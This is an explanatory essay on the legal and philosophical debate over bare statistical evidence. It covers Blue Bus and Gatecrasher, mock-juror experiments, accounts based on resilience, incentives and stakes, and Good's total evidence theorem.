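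The jurors had used the base rate to arrive at 80% but declined to act on it. This differs from neglecting the base rate, as people do in the cab problem, though people favour specific evidence in both cases.

Wells used tyre tracks to test whether jurors discount the share of traffic because it has nothing to do with this accident and would count against Blue Bus in every accident on the road. In this version of the case, an official compared the tracks on the dog's body with the tyres of both companies' buses. Eight in ten of the Blue buses could have left them, but only two in ten of the Grey ones. The bus that hit the dog made the tracks, so this evidence should meet Thomson's demand for a causal connection. It is also sensitive, because most Grey buses would have left different tracks. The jurors still mostly refused to find Blue Bus liable.

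They mostly did find Blue Bus liable when the official said he had used a matching technique that is right 80% of the time and believed a Blue bus was responsible. Wells concluded that people want evidence whose truth depends on the fact in dispute. If a Grey bus killed the dog, the official's belief is false, but the tracks still match 80% of the Blue buses and Blue Bus still has 80% of the traffic.

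Of the philosophical accounts, Smith's normic support fits these results best. Something must have gone wrong for an expert to identify the wrong company, but not for the tracks to come from one of the few Grey buses with matching tyres. There is also a simpler explanation for why the tracks failed to persuade jurors. In Tripp's version of the scenario, each company owns ten buses, so the tracks narrow the possible buses to eight Blue and two Grey, which still leaves jurors with a base rate, but for a smaller group.

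### Later tests

*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) challenged Wells's explanation. It repeated the basic result and then varied the scenario. In one version, a computer program identified the company instead of a human expert. Jurors were just as willing to accept its conclusion, so the effect does not depend on trust in a person. In another version, the expert believed that a Blue bus was responsible but admitted under cross-examination that it could have been a Grey one. Fewer jurors then found the company liable, although they gave the same probability that a Blue bus was responsible. This counts against Wells's theory, because the expert's belief would still be false if a Grey bus had done it.

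Niedermeier and colleagues proposed instead that jurors ask how easily they can imagine the defendant's innocence. A base rate makes this easy, because jurors learn from it about the Grey buses that might have been responsible. But jurors' ratings of how easily they could picture a Grey bus hitting the dog accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts. Tripp describes another 1999 study, in which Sykes and Johnson tried to explain the verdicts by how surprised jurors would be to learn that a Grey bus was responsible. Surprise helped to explain the verdicts when a witness said outright that Blue Bus had killed the dog, but not when jurors had only probabilities.

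Hal Arkes and colleagues replicated the effect in 2012 and found other ways to change verdicts without changing probabilities, such as adding a witness whom cross-examination had shown to be unreliable. They also asked jurors whether it is unfair to blame the company without proof that it hit the dog. Those who agreed were much less likely to find the company liable, whichever version they had read.

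Tripp ran a small replication for an undergraduate thesis, using tyre tracks and the weigh-station log. She varied the strength of the evidence, setting it at 80% or 40%. Across both levels, 44% of jurors who read about the log found the company liable, compared with 24% of those who read about the tracks. In the 80% versions, jurors who read about the tracks gave a slightly higher average probability than those who read about the log (77% against 69%), so doubts about the numbers cannot explain their reluctance to find the company liable.

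Only 92 of her 152 participants remained in the analysis. She excluded 38, or one in four, because they failed a quiz on the civil standard of proof immediately after reading its definition. This is a concern for all such experiments, since a verdict means little if the juror does not understand the standard of proof. But such confusion would not easily explain the Wells effect itself, because confused jurors should be about equally common whichever evidence they read.

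Perhaps jurors distrust inferences in general, not just statistics. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, report four experiments in which people remained reluctant to base liability on indirect evidence even after the researchers controlled for other explanations. They call this an anti-inference bias. A follow-up, *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*, reports seven more experiments and notes that the reluctance can persist even when indirect evidence is more reliable than direct evidence.

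If they are right, jurors make a distinction that the Second Circuit explicitly rejected, since Newman insisted that specific evidence could be circumstantial. But the bias cannot explain all of Wells's results. The weigh-station log is also indirect, because the attendant did not see the accident. Jurors had to infer that the bus he logged was the one that hit the dog, and two thirds of them did.

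### What the experiments can settle

People draw the line between specific and general evidence differently when they estimate a probability than when they decide liability. When estimating, they readily use a base rate that is the only evidence or suggests a cause, but they discount one that competes with evidence more closely tied to the case. When deciding liability, they seldom find a base rate sufficient, even if they fully accept it. They also seldom find physical evidence from the scene sufficient if it is presented as the proportion of buses that match. No single definition of specific evidence predicts all these judgments.

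These results also cannot show where the line should be, because a popular answer can be wrong. The most common answer to the cab problem is 80%, but we can count the cabs to confirm that the correct answer is 41%, whatever people find natural.

No such check exists for a verdict. Tripp calls the reluctance to find Blue Bus liable a "grave error in judgment" because the jurors put the probability well above the 50% that the civil standard requires. But this assumes that the standard is only a matter of probability, which defenders of specific evidence deny. The jurors who thought it unfair to blame the company without proof may have been correctly applying a different standard. Or they may have reached their verdict in some other way and found a respectable reason for it afterwards. We cannot tell which from a correlation between their answers and their verdicts.

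For the same reason, philosophers cannot use the Wells effect to show that bare statistics are inadequate. The effect shows that many people share their intuition, but many people also share the intuition that the cab was Blue. At least one influence on jurors is also a mistake on every account of specific evidence proposed so far. Arkes and colleagues found that a witness could change the verdict even after cross-examination had shown the witness to be unreliable. Such a witness adds nothing to a case, whether we ask about probability, causes or what needs explaining.

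## Why prefer specific evidence if it makes the conclusion no more probable?

Wells's jurors thought the Blue Bus Company about equally likely to have killed the dog on either kind of evidence, yet their verdicts differed depending on which kind they were given. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* describes a similar pair of cases at the rodeo. A police officer, whose testimony in such conditions is right about 90% of the time, testifies that Alice climbed the fence. The only evidence against John, another spectator, is that 900 of the 1,000 people present did not pay. Each is 90% likely to be a gatecrasher, so a court that finds against Alice but not John needs a reason other than the probability.

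Adams (2023) observes in *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* that writers can either vindicate or debunk this difference in treatment, and that few try to debunk it. Three of the answers below are vindications, and the fourth is that the difference is a mistake.

### How easily the next fact could change it

Bolinger notes in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that people and courts settle some claims because nobody can keep every possible error in mind. To settle a claim is to stop looking for evidence and act as if the claim were true. She thinks this is rational only if the probability is resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much, and the remaining doubt is too small to affect what one should do, given how bad a mistake would be.

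Bolinger thinks base rates usually fail the first condition. If 95 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard, each is 95% likely to be guilty, but we might then learn that one of them is a pacifist and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults. A difference between two groups' rates can even reverse when the groups are divided into smaller ones. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women had the higher admission rate within departments but the lower rate overall because more women had applied to the most selective departments.

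Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 spectators belong to the rodeo's supporters' club, and that 80 of them paid, compared with 20 of the other 900. Learning that John is a member would lower the probability that he gatecrashed from 90% to 20%, while learning that he isn't would raise it to about 98%.

But the same news would lower the probability that Alice gatecrashed just as much. On these figures, someone who paid is 36 times as likely as a gatecrasher to be a member. If that was also true on the day Alice attended, and the officer is no better or worse at recognising members, learning that she is a member divides her odds of having gatecrashed by 36 and leaves the probability at 20% too. Two equal probabilities stay equal after updating on a new fact with the same likelihood ratio.

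So any difference in resilience must come from which facts have not yet been found. The organisers know only that John attended, so they have plenty left to learn, while whoever tested the officer has already allowed for the light and the distance. An untested officer's testimony could be as fragile a basis for a verdict as the evidence about the crowd. Resilience seems to measure how thoroughly people have investigated, which can vary with either kind of evidence.

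Some bare statistics are also very resilient. If the warehouse foreman had drawn 90 of the 100 names by lot, each worker would be 90% likely to be a thief, and no discovery about a worker's debts, shift or pacifism would change that. Only evidence about the draw or what followed it could. Yet a verdict based on the draw alone seems to rest on bare statistics as much as a verdict against John does. Bolinger can accept this, since she says only that it is difficult, but "not necessarily impossible", for group rates to be resilient. Her first condition therefore explains our distrust of hasty statistics, like Schmalbeck's figure for taxis, better than our distrust of bare ones.

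### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Bolinger's second condition depends on the stakes. If a court wants to minimise the expected cost of its mistakes, it should convict when

$$\text{odds of guilt}>\frac{\text{cost of a wrongful conviction}}{\text{cost of a wrongful acquittal}}$$

She compares the yard where 95 of 100 prisoners took part in the attack with one where a single prisoner attacked and a witness who is right 85% of the time identifies him. She thinks the witness's testimony is enough to convict but the 95% figure is not. The odds of guilt are 19 to 1 in the first case and about 5.7 to 1 in the second. If a wrongful acquittal is equally bad in both cases, her two verdicts can both be correct only if a wrongful conviction is more than three times as bad in the first case as in the second.

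She gives two reasons why it might be. A policy of convicting people because they belong to some group raises the risk of a false conviction for every innocent member. This is worst when the group is stable, visible and hard to leave, as with race or gender, because the same people face the risk repeatedly. They may start avoiding public places and the police, which harms them even if nobody accuses them. A mistaken witness, by contrast, usually puts at risk whoever happens to resemble the culprit that day.

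The other reason is that some specific evidence lowers the stakes of a mistake. An innocent man who freely signs a confession has little ground for complaint when a court believes him. Bolinger extends this argument to other avoidable behaviour that suggests guilt, and more tentatively to testimony about such behaviour.

The argument is persuasive about race, but it fits the standard puzzles poorly. The spectators at one rodeo are an accidental group who will never face this risk together again, and all of them chose to attend. Bolinger accepts that people should be less troubled by statistics about such groups, yet these are the cases that first made philosophers suspicious of statistics. An innocent person whom a witness picks out by mistake has also done nothing to weaken his complaint.

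She also accepts that if eyewitnesses misidentify black men more often than others, black men have the same complaint against eyewitness evidence. That seems right, but it means the argument distinguishes fair from unfair distributions of error, and specific evidence can produce either.

### A reason to buy a ticket

Enoch and colleagues used sensitivity to explain why bare statistics do not give us knowledge, but they don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal justice systems you would choose for your children. System A convicts only when its courts know that the defendant is guilty, or meet some similar standard. System B sets a lower standard of this kind but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They call a preference for A "epistemological fetishism".

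Their own defence of specific evidence is about incentives, and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John is outside the stadium deciding whether to pay. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts rely on that figure, he will lose the case whether he pays or not. If few people are gatecrashers, he will win either way. His own choice barely changes the figure, so the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

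We can measure the incentive as

$$\text{fine}\times\big[P(\text{fined}\mid\text{gatecrashes})-P(\text{fined}\mid\text{pays})\big]$$

If fines are based on the base rate alone, gatecrashers and people who paid are equally likely to be fined, so even a large fine gives no incentive to buy a ticket. If fines are based on a witness who would accuse 70% of gatecrashers and 30% of those who paid, the incentive is 0.4 times the fine. Any fine above $25 would then make a $10 ticket worth buying.

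This argument gives sensitivity a practical use, because John's thought that he will be fined only if he gatecrashes becomes, at his trial, the claim that he would not have been fined if he had paid. But the argument works much less well for the Blue Bus Company. Suppose the company causes 70 untraceable accidents a year and its rival causes 30, and courts hold the company liable for all 100 because of its market share. If it prevents ten of its own accidents by hiring better mechanics, it pays ten fewer claims, so it still has an incentive to be careful, although it also pays unfairly for its rival's accidents. The rival has no such incentive, but neither company would have one if courts ignored market share.

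Enoch and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that incentives differ when no harm will occur unless the person causes it, and that companies make a different kind of decision from John's. They also concede that their argument seems to count against evidence of motive, which few people find objectionable. In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue that the original discussion of incentives goes wrong in important ways. They think toxic torts (claims over exposure to harmful substances) provide a much better incentive-based case for basing liability on statistical evidence.

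Such claims might differ from John's case because a company can change the rate of disease, whereas John cannot change the proportion of gatecrashers. Suppose that 100 people in a town would develop a disease each year anyway, and that a company's waste raises the number to 250. Each patient is 60% likely to be ill because of the waste, but no test can show which ones are. If a court refused to rely on these figures, the company would pay nothing and have no reason to clean up. Even if the court did rely on them, the ordinary civil standard would still distort the company's incentives. If the waste added only 90 cases, each patient's probability would be 47%, which is below the standard, and the company would again pay nothing.

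### Should good statistics be enough?

Krauss argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics alone should be able to support both civil and criminal verdicts. He starts from a presumption that courts should give all relevant evidence due weight, because ignoring it harms victims as well as defendants. He thinks philosophers have not shown that a verdict requires knowledge or full belief, even if they are right that a base rate cannot produce either. He points out that the civil jury instructions he sampled from several federal circuits do not mention knowledge.

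He also thinks philosophers exaggerate how much courts agree with them. American appeals courts have upheld convictions that depend on a DNA match alone. When patients could not tell which manufacturer had made the drug that injured them, some courts required each manufacturer to pay in proportion to its market share. In a case against Tyson Foods, the Supreme Court let workers use average times to show how much unpaid time they had spent putting on protective clothing.

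Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, describe a case even closer to Blue Bus. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a truck with a Hertz logo caused an accident, and Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks that carried its logo. A Michigan appeals court presumed that Hertz owned this one. However, somebody saw the logo on the truck, which complicates the example.

The strongest objection Krauss considers is that the organisers could win against everybody. In the original Gatecrasher, 501 of 1,000 people owe, say, $1 each, so the organisers are owed $501 but could collect $1,000 by suing everyone separately. Krauss offers several replies. One is to accept the result, since courts already tolerate the same rate of error when they decide a thousand unrelated claims. Another is that prosecutors already use one body of evidence against different people, as when Ohio tried two men for the same killing.

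His third reply is to charge each spectator in proportion to the probability that the spectator owes the money. At 50.1 cents each, the organisers would receive exactly the $501 they are owed. This stops them from profiting, but it doesn't make the individual outcomes more accurate overall. The 499 people who paid would each lose about 50 cents, and the 501 who didn't would each underpay by about 50 cents, for a total error of about $500, compared with $499 if everyone paid $1. Proportional payment replaces some large injustices with many small ones, and it has no obvious equivalent in criminal law, where nobody would sentence all 100 prisoners to 99% of a murderer's term.

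Krauss assumes that accuracy favours treating equal probabilities equally, and most of his opponents agree. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes this, pointing out that a threshold for conviction is not the same as the proportion of convictions that are correct. For example, a roll of *n* on a magic ten-sided die might mean that the defendant is guilty with probability *n*/10. Courts that convict only above 80% would then convict on a nine or a ten, and 95% of their convictions would be correct.

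Suppose a court can punish only a fixed number of gatecrashers a year and has more than enough cases of each kind above 80%. It will make fewer mistakes with whichever kind tends to lie further above the threshold. Recognising faces is a fairly stable skill, so some tested witnesses should be right almost every time. If most base rates were only just above 80%, a court that cared only about accuracy would prefer the witnesses. This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy can never favour specific evidence. But it gives no reason to distinguish Alice from John once we know that both are at 90%, and it would favour statistics wherever they were further above the threshold, as they often are with DNA.

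### When several statistics agree

People may also be less hostile to statistics than the standard examples suggest. Ross, in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, adds evidence to Blue Bus one piece at a time. The Blue company runs 75% of the buses on a route and the Red company runs the rest. The bus in the accident left tyre marks that 90% of Blue buses and 5% of Red ones could have made. It also lost a hubcap of a type found on 96% of Blue buses and 2% of Red ones. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent within each company, the odds grow quickly:

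| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the bus was Blue | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buses on the route | – | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Tyre marks | 18 | 54 to 1 | 98.2% |
| Hubcap | 48 | 2,592 to 1 | 99.96% |

Ross finds it hard to believe that a court should still leave the victim without compensation. The criminal version combines Prison Yard with a DNA match on a knife found at the scene, with a one in ten million chance that the match is coincidental. If statistics could never support a verdict, adding more statistics should not help.

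Ross argues that none of the leading theories can explain the change. According to Ross, sensitivity fails because the evidence would have been the same if a Red bus had been responsible. But the marks and the hubcap, like the tyre tracks in Wells's experiment, are traces that most Red buses would not have left, so they pass both the sensitivity test and Thomson's causal test.

A fairer test would add only general evidence. Suppose Blue buses have 18 times as many accidents per mile as Red ones. That would give the same odds of 54 to 1 as the tyre marks, without any trace from the scene. It is much less clear that people would be happy to hold the company liable for this accident, so Ross's examples may show only that specific evidence can take the form of percentages.

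Ross's own explanation is psychological. Jurors tend to organise evidence into a story, and a skidding bus that loses a hubcap makes a better story than a market share. Innocence also becomes harder to imagine when it requires several coincidences. But people make the same distinction even when the probabilities are equal. They are readier to say they know they won't win three lotteries in a row than that they know they won't win one huge lottery with the same odds. Ross concludes that perhaps we should distrust our reaction to the combined evidence, but that we would then also have to distrust our original preference for eyewitnesses, since a witness provides a vivid story too.

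### Why use both kinds of evidence?

All four answers concern verdicts, but an older rule, the principle of total evidence, applies to probabilities. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap formulated this principle, which requires people to take account of all their available evidence when they work out how probable something is. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz justifies it with a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967. Schurz also points out that the principle amounts to Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest reference class when the prediction is about one individual.

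Good was answering a question from A. J. Ayer. If a horse has one probability of winning given its jockey, and another given everything we know about the race, both figures can be correct relative to their evidence. Why should we base our bet on the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had asked the same thing in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). If we notice a mark on its back and know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards, we prefer 1/5, although the first calculation was also correct.

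Good's answer is that using free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Let the hypotheses be H₁, H₂ and so on, let the possible results of an observation be E₁, E₂ and so on, and let uᵢⱼ be the value of choosing act j if Hᵢ is true. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing one act now. Someone who looks can always do what he would have done anyway, so he cannot expect to do worse. He can expect to do better if some possible result would change his choice.

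The warehouse example shows that this applies to both kinds of evidence. Suppose investigators are deciding whether to search Alex's flat. A search gains 30 points if he is a thief and loses 10 if he is innocent, so it is worthwhile if he is more than 25% likely to be guilty. They know that the foreman drew either 10 names or 50, with equal probability, which makes Alex 30% likely to be guilty. Before deciding, they can find out how many names the foreman drew, ask Alex for an alibi, or do both.

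| What they find out first | Expected value of the decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 |
| Whether Alex has an alibi | 5.1 |
| How many names the foreman drew | 5.0 |
| Both | 5.9 |

The general evidence is almost as useful as the specific evidence here, and using both is better than using either alone. An investigator who ignored the draw because it was "only statistical" would lose 0.8 points.

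Good extended the argument to evidence people already have by treating it as a record they can consult with negligible effort. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain information, such as a witness's report that we only partly trust. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not generally hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A court that refused to average over unknown settings, as Di Bello and colleagues recommend for profiles, could not rely on the theorem.

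The theorem also assumes that looking at the evidence does not change the facts. According to the incentive argument, it can, because knowing that a court will rely on base rates may affect how many people gatecrash. Similarly, according to Bolinger's argument about stakes, some group statistics are not free to use. Both arguments can therefore justify a rule against certain statistics without contradicting Good. But such a rule may still make verdicts less accurate, and Bolinger is too optimistic in saying that following it has no epistemic cost.

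The theorem supports Krauss's case for using statistics, but not for treating them as sufficient. It does not determine how probable guilt must be before a court should act, because that depends on how we value the outcomes. It also does not require anyone to investigate forever. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes apparent exceptions to Good's principle as cases where learning has a hidden drawback, which one must weigh against the quality of the choice.

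If the investigators already know that the foreman drew 50 names, asking for an alibi raises the expected value from 10 to 11.75, so it is worth up to 1.75 points of their time. If they know that he drew 10, asking is worth nothing, because even without an alibi Alex would be only 17% likely to be guilty, and they still wouldn't search. A probability that is far from resilient can therefore be good enough to act on if no available evidence would change the decision.

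This gives a court a limited reason to treat Alice and John differently. If the court could easily find out more about John, perhaps by checking camera footage, it should do so before deciding. The tests on the officer, by contrast, may have left little to discover about Alice. Once nothing more can be learned about either, a court that still wants to find only against Alice has to show that a verdict against John would have some further drawback.
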